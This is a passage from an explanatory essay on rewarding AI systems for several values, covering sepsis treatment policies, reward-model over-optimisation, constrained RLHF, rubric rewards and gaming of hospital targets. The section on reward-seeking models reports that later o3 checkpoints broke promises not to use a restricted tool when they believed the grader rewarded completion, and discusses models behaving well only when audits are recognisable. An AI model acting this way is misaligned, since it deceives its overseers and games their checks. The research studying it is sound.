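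Longer treatments make this worse, because the method multiplies the ratios for every step. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, one patient in 8 matches the policy for three steps, but only one in 8,192 for thirteen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) found in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that an estimate for a sepsis policy used on average only 25 of 3,855 test patients. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. One version of the method gave its highest score to a policy of never giving either treatment, because it kept only the patients who had needed neither.

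A simpler check compares death rates between patients whose doses matched the policy's and patients whose doses didn't. Deaths were lowest among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's, but Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which is enough to produce this pattern.

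Records can also lack information that doctors had. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag trained a policy on records from a simple sepsis simulator after hiding patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. The policy scored well in off-policy evaluation but did badly when the researchers ran it in the simulator. In one case it stopped treating a patient whose glucose was dangerously low, because the other vital signs were normal.

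Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician partly because, in their own analysis, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that such an estimate relies on only the healthiest patients, and that their policy could not have the same bias because it gave more vasopressor than doctors did. The reply is reasonable about the direction of the bias, but it doesn't solve the problem of small samples. By their count, doctors had chosen the recommended combination no more than 5% of the time in 237 of the 750 states. They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

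Later studies examined how doctors respond to such advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) measured how often critical-care doctors chose the treatment that experts rated highest, and how often they would have done so by always following the AI. Both studies are about prescribing, so they can't show whether patients would do better. Zhao's *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) reviews the wider field and finds many policies but little evidence from their use in care.

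### Survival alone or survival with other values

A reward for survival is sparse because the system gets only one number after many decisions, which makes it hard to work out which decisions helped. Like the earlier count of recoveries, the reward also does not measure how well survivors live afterwards. Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients from whom doctors had withdrawn treatment, because those doctors were no longer trying to prolong life. The AI Clinician therefore had few chances to learn from doctors who put comfort first.

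The argument for rewarding only survival is that adding other obvious measures to the reward can be harmful. Komorowski and colleagues point to trials in which improving blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) adds that preventing organ damage and preventing death may conflict for some patients.

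If designers want intermediate rewards only to speed up learning, they can add them without changing which policy is best. They give each state a score Φ and, for each move from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on future rewards. With no discount (γ = 1), a patient whose score rises from 3 to 7 and falls back to 3 earns the system 4 points and then costs it 4. In the earlier rehabilitation example, the system would gain 5 points when a patient entered rehabilitation, nothing for each further day, and lose 5 when the patient left, so it would have no reason to keep anyone there. But a reward that can't change the best policy can't add a new value either. Riachi and colleagues note that two well-known sepsis rewards don't have this form, so their extra terms can change the treatment.

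One of those rewards penalised organ failure, and the resulting policy gave lower doses to the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had been treated heavily, and many had done badly, so the records contained almost no evidence of how they would fare without heavy treatment. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same tendency with a reward for survival alone. Changing the number of values rewarded would not have supplied the missing evidence.

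### How the policy changes with the reward

Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, trained the same algorithm on four rewards, using records of 25,370 intensive-care stays. The first reward counted only survival. The second added organ failure and blood lactate, and the third instead added a warning score based on vital signs. For the fourth, a language model read discharge summaries and rated each patient's course from 1 to 5, and a second network learned a reward that ranked patients in the same order.

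The researchers measured how far doctors' doses were from each policy's and whether patients did worse as the distance grew. They didn't compare the policies' estimated values because each reward has its own scale. The table gives the change in patient outcomes for each standard deviation of extra distance, after adjusting for age and several measures of illness.

| Reward | Odds of death | Days alive without organ support in the first week | Fluid per four hours |
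|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 65% higher | 0.62 fewer | 18 ml more |
| Organ failure, lactate and survival | 65% higher | 0.64 fewer | 17 ml more |
| Vital signs and survival | 36% higher | 0.49 fewer | 32 ml more |
| Discharge summaries | 62% higher | 0.84 fewer | 61 ml more |

Adding organ failure and lactate to the reward made almost no difference on these measures, while using the discharge summaries produced a policy more closely associated with recovery and lighter treatment. The policies depend on the reward, but the table doesn't show that following any of them would help patients, because doctors who depart from a low-dose policy are mostly giving more treatment, often to sicker people. The researchers compared the policies with a random one, which did poorly. They didn't include a policy that never treats, although one had looked deceptively good in the earlier evaluations.

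The reward based on vital signs includes survival, but its weights can still rank an early death above a long illness that the patient survives. The system loses up to 1 point for abnormal vital signs at each step except the last, which counts as −1 for death or 0 for survival. Suppose a patient has a warning score of 10 out of 20 throughout. The total before discounting is −8.5 if the patient survives all 18 steps and −1.5 if the patient dies at the second. A penalty for death of more than 17 would have prevented this. The results do not show that the trained policy hastened deaths, though it had the weakest association with survival of the four.

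Using the discharge summaries still requires such judgements. The language model's instructions give a sudden, early death a 1 and a prolonged, expected death a 2. This may be sensible when judging treatment, but some patients would prefer the sudden death. The model's ratings exactly matched those of individual doctors 72% of the time, about as often as the doctors agreed with each other, but the model and the doctors all used the same scale.

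Large changes in the weights sometimes have little effect. Riachi and colleagues describe a study by Yu and colleagues on ventilators and sedatives, in which the reward combined vital signs, time on the ventilator and successful removal of the breathing tube. With equal weights, the policy matched doctors' sedative doses 53.5% of the time. With very different weights inferred from doctors' behaviour, it matched 54.2% of the time. Policies learned with three random sets of weights matched much less often. The values overlap, since a failed removal disturbs vital signs and prolongs time on the ventilator, so quite different weights can favour the same treatment.

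Cheng and colleagues, also discussed in Riachi and colleagues' survey, developed a policy for ordering blood tests that kept four objectives separate: limiting organ failure, prompting treatment, gaining information and saving money. The policy ordered a test only if testing was better on all four, within a tolerance for each. But blood tests don't directly affect organ failure. Doctors test the sickest patients most, and many of them stay sick, so the records made frequent testing look harmful. Keeping the objectives separate didn't correct this. The evaluation was also unreliable, since it estimated that ordering tests at random 1% of the time would yield more information than the doctors' much more frequent testing.

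### Choosing weights and setting exclusions

Zhao argues that the weights in a healthcare reward contain judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs, and that testing other weights should be a primary part of any study. If small changes to the weights lead to very different policies, Zhao considers this evidence that the reward is poorly specified, and not a basis for choosing the best policy.

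Rewarding shorter stays, for example, can encourage a hospital to send patients home too early. Suppose a system scores survival as 100 and death as −100, and subtracts a few points for each day in hospital. Sending a certain patient home six days early raises the risk of death by 10 percentage points, which lowers the expected survival score by 20 points. If the penalty is 3 points a day, leaving early avoids 18 points of penalty, so the system keeps the patient. At 4 points a day, it avoids 24, so the system sends the patient home. If the hospital doesn't count deaths after discharge, any daily penalty is enough to make the system send the patient home early.

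Zhao also warns against using only large penalties to represent hard clinical exclusions, which are things that must never be done to a patient. Suppose a hospital forbids sending unstable patients home, and a final examination would identify them. The system gains 2 points whenever it skips the examination, because a bed becomes free sooner, and loses 1,000 for each unstable patient it discharges. If one patient in 1,000 is unstable, a system that skips the examination for 10,000 patients gains 20,000 points and loses about 10,000, so it scores higher by skipping even though it sends about ten unstable patients home.

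A penalty of 3,000 would stop this, but skipping the examination would still increase the total reward in any group where fewer than one patient in 1,500 is unstable. Limiting unstable discharges to an average of one in 1,000 would allow the same ten. An exclusion would prohibit discharging anyone without the examination, however many beds that would free. The ten patients would then stay in hospital, provided the examination identified them, and the hospital would give up the earlier discharges.

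## Language models trained or judged on several criteria

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, offer a more direct test of the proposal than hospital records do, although they produce text instead of treating patients. A developer can train copies of one model on different rewards and compare what they write, while nobody can treat the same sepsis patients again under a different reward. Developers also increasingly reward these models for several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and safety.

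### When a higher score means a worse answer

The usual training method starts with people comparing pairs of answers. A reward model learns to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually also subtract from the score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often writes things that the original model would rarely have written.

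The reward model is only a proxy for people's judgement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a model is trained too much against such a proxy. They used a separate "gold standard" reward model as the true objective because human ratings are expensive. As training raised the proxy's score, the gold-standard score first rose and then fell. This is called reward-model over-optimisation, and the four-value ward showed the same pattern when the reward contained recovery alone. Symptoms of over-optimisation in language models include wordy answers and invented facts that make the model sound like an expert.

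### Several estimates of one value

Adding reward models doesn't necessarily add values. The reward models in an ensemble are all trained to predict the same judgement, such as the overall quality of an answer, and differ only in details such as their random starting points. The ensemble resembles the hospital that measures recovery in three ways.

An ensemble of reward models helps when its members make different mistakes. Suppose a good answer deserves 6 points and a padded one deserves 5. All five models in an ensemble give the good answer 6, but one overrates padding and gives the padded answer 9, while the other four give it 5. Used alone, that one model would rank the padded answer higher. The padded answer's average score is 5.8 and its lowest is 5, so the good answer wins whether the ensemble uses the average or the minimum. But if all five models were trained on judgments from people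 who tended to favour long answers, they might all give the padded answer 7. Its average and minimum would then both be 7, and it would win.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a gold-standard reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, and deliberately made a quarter of the training comparisons wrong. When a system chose the best of many sampled answers, cautious ways of combining the ensemble's scores almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, the ensemble reduced over-optimisation on its own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty.

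Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles were more reliable when their members were trained separately from the start, on large amounts of text, and not just in the final training on people's preferences. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar errors.

A standard formula shows how much shared errors matter. If each of n reward models has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is

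σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

An ensemble of five models reduces the typical error to 0.45σ if the models' errors are independent, but only to 0.77σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even a thousand models reduce it only to 0.71σ. Even an ensemble with no error couldn't fix the original triage reward, which was precise but measured the wrong thing.

### Several different values

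Reward models for different qualities can supply information that an ensemble lacks. Vamplew and colleagues describe some examples in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. Wu and colleagues added up separate scores for factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues adjusted the balance among 19 objectives, including honesty, verbosity and safety, according to the context.

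Each of these scores is still a proxy, so each can become misleading under enough optimisation pressure. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied how this happens when a reward has two components. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One component, METEOR, compared the words and phrasing of the model's reply with those of a reference reply. The other used a trained network to check whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information.

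As a stand-in for the true objective, the researchers averaged other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety. They first trained models on each component alone, without a KL penalty. In both cases, this average rose and then fell. They call the value of a component at which the average starts to fall its proxy point.

They then used all these training runs to estimate the true score for each combination of METEOR and intent. The best combination differed from the pair of proxy points they had found separately. The two components are correlated, so training on one also changes the other, and the point at which a higher METEOR score stops helping depends on the intent score. In later tests, limits that accounted for this correlation worked better than limits found one component at a time.

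This is a problem for anyone who wants to add values gradually. A hospital might run one pilot scheme that rewards pain relief and another that rewards early discharge, and find a safe level for each, but those levels may no longer be safe when it rewards both.

### Stopping each component at its limit

With fixed weights, a system keeps pushing on every component for as long as training lasts. Moskovitz and colleagues instead gave each component its proxy point as a target. Their most successful version keeps the language model as close as possible to the original, on condition that every component hits its target. Training maximises

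closeness to the original + Σ ξᵢ(vᵢ − θᵢ),

where vᵢ is the current value of component i, θᵢ is its target and ξᵢ is its weight. The weights change during training. While a component is below its target, its weight rises. Once the component passes the target, its weight falls and can become negative, so training pushes the component back down.

This version and a similar one that required each component only to reach its target both scored higher on the true objective than ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the researchers allowed ten preliminary runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the targets. The constrained model was also more stable when they trained it for three times as long, which matters because the best fixed weights depend on when training stops.

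The method did worse when the targets were 10% too high or too low. Another constrained version, which still maximised both components but tried to keep them below their limits, also did worse, probably because training became unstable.

The same idea applies to the triage ward, where two measures that fail as rewards can work as targets. No weights on the recovery rate and the share of critical patients admitted could select the best allocation. But suppose the hospital sets targets of exactly 66.7% for the recovery rate and exactly half for the share of critical patients admitted. With all thirty beds full, the only group that meets both targets is 20 serious and 10 critical patients, which gives the maximum of 39.5 recoveries.

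The targets have to be accurate, though. If the hospital sets the recovery rate 10% too high, at 73.3%, the system admits 11 mild, 9 serious and 10 critical patients, and total recoveries fall to 34.3. Loose targets can also fail, as the acceptable ranges did earlier.

Someone therefore has to measure the true objective often enough to find the targets. Moskovitz and colleagues did this by calculating a formula, but a hospital would have to follow up all sixty patients under a range of allocations. This could still be practical if the hospital had to do it only occasionally and could use the proxy measures the rest of the time.

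Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation needed by searching for the targets during a single training run. They started with a few combinations, checked the true score for each, and moved towards the better ones. This achieved strong results with much less computation, although the search sometimes settled on a combination that was better than similar ones but not the best overall. They warn that the range of workable targets was small, which made the search easier, and that the method needs testing with more than two components. A ward with five values would have a much larger range to search.

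### Many written criteria

A rubric reward extends the use of separate values. Designers write a list of criteria, a language model grades an answer against each one, and the reward is the sum or weighted sum of the results. Designers can add a value by adding a sentence to the list.

Suppose a hospital trains a language model to write advice for patients going home. Its rubric rewards clear instructions on medicines and a list of warning signs. The model learns to list every possible warning sign, so patients can't find the important ones. The hospital adds a criterion for brevity, and the long lists no longer score well. Later it adds criteria for kindness, plain language and follow-up appointments. Each addition rules out answers that the earlier rubric wrongly rewarded.

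However, a long rubric can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rubric has fifty equally weighted criteria, one of which is a correct dose. An answer that gives a dangerous dose but meets every other criterion scores 98%, while an answer that gives the correct dose but fails two style criteria scores 96%. With only five criteria, the answer with the dangerous dose would score 80%. The hospital could avoid this problem by making the correct dose a minimum requirement instead of one item in a sum.

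Fifty criteria also aren't independent checks if one model grades them all. If that grader scores confident writing too highly, a confident tone can raise an answer's scores for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The ensemble has the same problem, although here the criteria describe different values. Using different graders for different criteria might reduce the problem, provided the graders don't share the weakness.

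Some evidence suggests that training on several desirable traits can help. OpenAI reported broad improvements on alignment tests after training models in realistic scenarios and rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce this with open models and their own data because OpenAI's training data and environments weren't public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 prompts per step, or 51,200 answers in total.

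The trained model improved on the same traits in subjects outside its training. It also did better on other alignment tests and was less likely to misbehave when asked to play a hostile character. Results on two newer models were much weaker. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their artificial training data wasn't good enough for those models, which also had less room to improve. So the benefit isn't specific to OpenAI's data, but it seems to depend on the model and the quality of the examples.

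### Automated Parliaments

*Automated Parliaments* (Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler, 2023) proposes a group of AI delegates that each represent a different perspective. In the moral version, one delegate represents deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules. Another represents utilitarianism, which judges them by their effect on total wellbeing, and a third represents virtue ethics, which considers what a person of good character would do. The paper argues that such a parliament would be "far more difficult" for an AI to game because it takes account of several theories independently.

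Each delegate drafts an answer to a question, and the other delegates revise it in turn. All the delegates then score the finished drafts from 0 to 1. The system multiplies each score by the designers' confidence in the scoring delegate's theory, adds the results for each draft and chooses the draft with the highest total.

This last step is linear weighting, so it can fail to select the compromise a parliament should produce. With equal weights, a draft that scores 1, 1 and 0 under three theories has a higher average than one that scores 0.65 under all three.

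The paper also describes how the delegates might game one another. Each delegate earns reward for revisions that the others like, so it might abandon its own theory to score well with them. In one example, the deontological delegate recommends sacrificing one person to save five because the other two delegates will approve. As a partial safeguard, a delegate gets a bonus for a winning revision only if that revision also scores high enough under its own theory.

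Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the scoring part of the design. People scored answers to contentious moral questions under the three theories. The researchers showed 40 of these examples to each of three chatbots and asked for three scores on each of 20 new items. For comparison, they asked the same chatbots for one score per item, without examples. The table shows the total squared difference from the human scores, so lower is better.

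| Chatbot | One score, no examples | Three scores, 40 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 4.60 | 2.98 |
| Bard | 12.23 | 3.39 |
| ChatGPT | 10.6 | 3.78 |

The average reduction was 57.3%, which the paper calls strong evidence that evaluators with several scores are closer to human ethics. But the single-score chatbots had a harder task, because each had to match three different numbers with one. For example, one answer rejects taking organs from prisoners without consent, even to save lives. Its human scores are 0.9 for deontology, 0 for utilitarianism and 0.7 for virtue ethics. The best single score is the average, 0.53, which still has a total squared error of 0.45.

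Across all 20 items, the best possible single scores would have a total error of 2.77, lower than that of any of the three parliaments. Most of the error for Bard and ChatGPT in the comparison therefore came from choosing the wrong single number, not from being limited to one. The 40 examples might have corrected much of this error. A fairer comparison would have given both versions the same examples and tested how well each predicted the average human score.

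In one example, the question is whether to give medical resources to the patients most likely to survive. The answer given is yes, because "maximizing lives saved should guide the distribution of limited resources". The human scores are 0.6 for deontology, 1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The writer may have been thinking of patients who would all die without treatment, in which case treating those most likely to survive also saves the most lives. On the sixty-patient ward these aims conflict, because admitting those most likely to survive leads to about eight fewer recoveries.

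A parliament that learned from this example could approve the original triage failure by a large majority. The three theories differ on what matters, but here their verdicts would all depend on the same mistaken belief about which patients benefit from a bed, and adding a fourth theory wouldn't correct that belief.

The claim about gaming remains untested, because the chatbots rated answers that people had already written, and no person or model was trying to raise the evaluators' scores. A proper test would involve training a language model to write answers that the parliament scores highly, then asking independent people whether the answers had improved. It would also compare the parliament with a single evaluator after the same amount of training. In this experiment the same chatbot supplied all three scores, so a weakness in that chatbot could affect every delegate.

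### Models that try to please the grader

A more capable language model can reason about who is scoring it and what they want, rather than only producing text that happens to score well. Researchers call this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the boat that circled the lagoon as an example of reward hacking without reward-seeking, because the program had no concept of a reward. By contrast, a reward-seeking model might consider cheating on a software test but decide against it because a grader would probably notice, in which case it behaves as its designers intended but for the wrong reason.

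Behaviour alone can't reveal this reason if the grader rewards what the designers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore trained models to believe that the grader and the designers disagreed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers, in which the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If the model tries to satisfy the grader, the two copies should behave differently.

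The researchers could have put these preferences in the prompt, but models often treat such statements as a test. One model that identified the conflict chose the user's preference because it predicted that graders would reward that choice.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

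| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted, much more than the early version's did. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than it had before, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty, so these figures don't mean that the documents made models more dishonest overall.

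Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of programming style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions more often followed the grader over users, developers and an invented European regulation. Their preferences among those other authorities changed comparatively little, so training hadn't simply made them more obedient to everyone.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes three models that the team had trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured authority each time. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack also followed the grader much more than the ordinary version did. The difference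 between its two copies was 86 points, compared with 33 points for the ordinary version.

Other models may not develop this tendency to the same degree. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), a researcher writing as vigji tried to reproduce the result with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect didn't appear. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right, but not every training run produces the rise seen in o3.

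The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Rewarding an omitted value can therefore greatly improve a reward-seeking model's behaviour, as long as the model believes that somebody is grading that value.

A model's behaviour may change when it predicts that honesty is not being graded. For example, a model on a hospital ward might keep its promises to patients 91% of the time when it predicts that the hospital is grading honesty, but 13% of the time when it predicts that only completed tasks count. If the hospital audits honesty on one day in ten and the model can identify those days, the audits will find that it keeps 91% of its promises, although the true figure over all days will be about 21%. Adding dignity and pain relief to the audit would produce two more results that could be misleading in the same way.

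### Whether more criteria encourage reward-seeking

Adding criteria might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies such as seeking reward, which work across many types of task with different ways of scoring answers.

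To see why this could happen, suppose a model has 1,000 rounds of training. If they all come from one environment, a habit that works only there can be reinforced in all 1,000. If they are split evenly among 100 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced in just 10 rounds. But working out what the grader rewards can succeed in every environment, so that strategy can still be reinforced in all 1,000.

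*Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model. In the model, even if reward-seeking is very rare at the start, enough variety in the training environments lets it dominate by the end. Making it ten times rarer at the start only multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor. Variety should also favour useful general skills, such as careful reasoning, because they too work in many environments. The prediction therefore doesn't mean that varied training produces only reward-seekers.

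This prediction doesn't necessarily apply to a longer list of values. If a hospital rewards the same five values in the same way for every patient, the reward is more complete, but the environments are no more varied. A model can learn fixed habits that satisfy all five values, such as checking for pain before every decision, and training will reinforce those habits each time. Going from one value to five therefore doesn't obviously make the model more likely to reason about the grader.

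Rubrics that change from task to task are different because no fixed habit scores well on all of them. One case might reward brevity, the next detailed explanation and the next caution about drugs. A model that guesses what each rubric contains has an advantage, much as it would across varied environments. The prediction therefore seems likely to hold for changing rubrics too, though this is an inference from the framework, not an experimental result. Showing the model each rubric might weaken the effect, since the model would no longer have to guess, but it would also tell the model exactly what it could neglect.

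Adding criteria is also unlikely to remove reward-seeking once it has developed. Højmark and colleagues point out that a competent reward-seeker can score just as well during training as a model that cares about the intended goal. If both satisfy every criterion, the reward doesn't distinguish between them. A hospital could at least make its audits random and impossible to recognise, so that a reward-seeking model had to behave well every day. That would protect only the values the audits measured, and only while the model couldn't tell when they were happening.

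## Hospitals judged by a single indicator

Health services have worked to numerical targets for decades, so there is a good deal of evidence about how people act in the triage system's position. Staff can raise a figure without improving care in three ways. The first is to select patients who are likely to do well, as the triage system does when it admits mild cases first. The second is to alter records. If 20 of a ward's 30 patients recover, the ward can raise its recovery rate from 67% to 80% by relabelling five of the other ten as transfers and leaving them out. The third is to move effort away from unmeasured work, for instance by closing an outpatient clinic to free nurses for the ward.

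### The recovery rate in talking therapies

The closest real counterpart to the triage hospital is NHS Talking Therapies, which treats anxiety and depression in England and was called Improving Access to Psychological Therapies (IAPT) until 2023. Patients regularly fill in questionnaires about their symptoms, and they count as recovered if their scores fall from above the clinical thresholds to below them. The programme aims for at least 50% of patients to recover, a target it first met in January 2017, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *The IAPT Manual*. Its payment-by-results system also tied part of the payment to clinical outcomes.

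NHS England divides the number of patients who recover by the number who finish a course of treatment, excluding those who scored below the thresholds at the start. In May 2026 the calculation was 24,704 ÷ (50,884 − 2,136), or 50.7%. Finishing a course means attending at least two sessions, so patients who leave after one don't affect the rate.

Many people do leave before finishing treatment. PoliticsHome's *Falling Mental Health Waiting Lists "Skewed" By Drop-Outs* reports that 1.24 million people entered treatment in 2021/22 and 688,000 finished a course. The official recovery rate was 50.2%, but at most 345,000 people recovered, or 28% of those who entered. The 28% figure is probably too harsh, because some people may need only one session and others were still in treatment when the year ended.

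The rate therefore gives services a reason to prefer some patients to others. In January 2023, according to the Nuffield Trust's *NHS Talking Therapies (IAPT) programme*, 55% of patients from the least deprived tenth of areas who finished treatment recovered, compared with 42% from the most deprived tenth. Suppose a service treats 100 patients from each group. On average 97 recover, a rate of 48.5%, which misses the 50% target. If 38 of the patients from the most deprived areas leave after one session, the rate rises to 50% and the service meets the target, although 16 fewer people recover.

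Nobody has shown that services do this on purpose. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, quotes experts who say the target may be leading some areas to tighten their entry criteria. The Independent reported that the researcher Elizabeth Cotton surveyed 650 IAPT employees in 2019, and 41% said someone had asked them to manipulate data. One therapist said a manager had advised completing forms on clients' behalf. This testimony is serious, but the respondents may not be typical, and the survey doesn't show how many records anyone changed. The NHS told PoliticsHome that most people who don't complete treatment have more serious mental health problems than the service is designed for. That explanation would be innocent, but it would also mean the rate leaves out many of the sickest patients.

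Critics and defenders also disagree about whom the rate should cover. Pulse reported that when University of Chester researchers questioned the official figures, the academics who had made the economic case for the programme called the researchers' analyses flawed. The defenders have a good point about missing data. *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England* reports that the programme records outcomes for 97% of patients who finish a course. Earlier services recorded outcomes for fewer than 40%, and probably overestimated their results because patients with missing data tend to do worse. Better treatment may also explain part of the rise to 50%. *Improvement in IAPT outcomes over time* investigates this by comparing outcomes with changes in how services deliver therapy.

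The omission of some patients from the recovery rate is well documented, but deliberate selection and falsified records are allegations. *Recovery, completion and further referral after Improving Access to Psychological Therapies*, a study of Norfolk and Waveney, suggests reporting recovery among everyone who starts treatment, which is the same fix as counting recoveries among all sixty patients in the triage example.

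NHS England has instead added a second measure, reliable improvement, which requires a patient's scores to change by a large enough amount. The depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27, and scores of 10 or more count as clinical. A patient who goes from 25 to 11 has improved a lot but doesn't count as recovered, while one who goes from 10 to 9 can count as recovered after hardly any change. The second measure corrects both errors, but it covers only people who finish a course of treatment, so a service can still improve both figures by losing patients who were unlikely to get better.

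Waiting times show a similar gap. The national standard is that 75% of patients who finish treatment should have waited less than six weeks for their first session, and in 2021/22 services achieved 91.1%. The average wait was 21 days for the first session, but 50 days between the first and second, which the standard doesn't cover. Services may have shifted effort to shortening the measured wait, or they may have had too few therapists for the later sessions.

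### Report cards for heart surgeons

Heart surgery provides stronger evidence of selection. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass operations. It added rates for each surgeon in 1992, and Pennsylvania published both in November 1992. A bad result could damage a surgeon's reputation and reduce referrals.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in these two states with trends in the rest of the country from 1987 to 1994. It used the records of all elderly Medicare patients who had a heart attack (about 1.8 million cases) or a bypass (about 970,000). The heart attack patients make the study convincing. Surgeons' choices about whom to operate on don't affect who is in that group, so selection can't improve its results.

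After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere, judging by their hospital use in the previous year. A heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and the whole increase was among patients who had not been in hospital the year before. Sicker patients also had fewer angioplasties, an alternative procedure for opening arteries. Their rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 points; the rate among all heart attack patients was 9.4%. In one version of the analysis their death rate rose by 0.8 points, but in the other the rise wasn't statistically significant.

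Other researchers had reached the opposite conclusion. Hannan and colleagues (1994) credited New York's programme with a large fall in deaths after bypass surgery. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that these deaths fell faster in New York than nationally. They also found no increase in elderly New Yorkers leaving the state for surgery, which might have happened if local surgeons were turning them away.

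Dranove and colleagues found the same improvement when they looked only at patients who had a bypass, whose deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. The benefit disappeared when they included everyone who had a heart attack. The two measures differ in the same way as the recovery rate of admitted patients and the number of recoveries among all sixty. A falling death rate among surgical patients is therefore poor evidence of better care, though surgeons may still have improved, since patient selection and better surgery can both lower the rate.

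In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from Dranove and colleagues' study and a later one that report cards affect patient selection and quality of care only when the public can see them.

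The study is limited because only two states published the report cards and it covers at most their first four years, before weak surgeons had much time to leave the field or improve. One clear benefit of the report cards was that teaching hospitals took a larger share of the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have an operation. California and Wisconsin reported deaths this way, and the researchers found no robust sign that bypass surgery there had shifted towards healthier patients.

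### Risk adjustment and how hospitals can game it

New York had already tried to prevent selection. Its report cards used risk adjustment, which compares a hospital's results with what its mix of patients would lead one to expect:

adjusted score = actual recoveries ÷ expected recoveries.

On the triage ward, 27.6 of the thirty admitted patients recover when the mild are admitted first. The same number would be expected to recover under average doctors, so the score is 1. When the serious are admitted first, 20 recover, as expected, and the score is still 1. Risk adjustment removes the reason to prefer mild patients without adding a reason to prefer serious ones. The system would have no reason to favor 39.5 total recoveries over 31.6, because the adjusted score measures how well a ward treats its patients, not whether it chose the patients who gain most from a bed.

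Even this neutrality depends on the records containing everything that doctors know. Suppose half of the serious patients are frail and have a 70% chance of recovery in a bed, and the other half are robust and have a 90% chance, but the records list them all as serious with an 80% chance. A ward that admits ten robust patients will average 9 recoveries, while the expected number calculated from the records is 8, so it scores 1.125 on them without treating anyone better. Dranove and colleagues point out that doctors nearly always know more about a patient than the database contains.

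Hospitals can also change the expected number of recoveries. If the ward that gives mild patients priority records five of them as serious, its expected recoveries fall from 27.6 to 26.7 and its score rises to 1.03. Something like this may have happened in New York. Green and Wintfeld (1995) found that the reported share of bypass patients with chronic obstructive lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years, and they attributed 41% of the fall in risk-adjusted deaths to increased reporting of such risk factors. Hospitals may have exaggerated, or they may have started to record conditions they had previously left out, and either change would lower the adjusted death rate.

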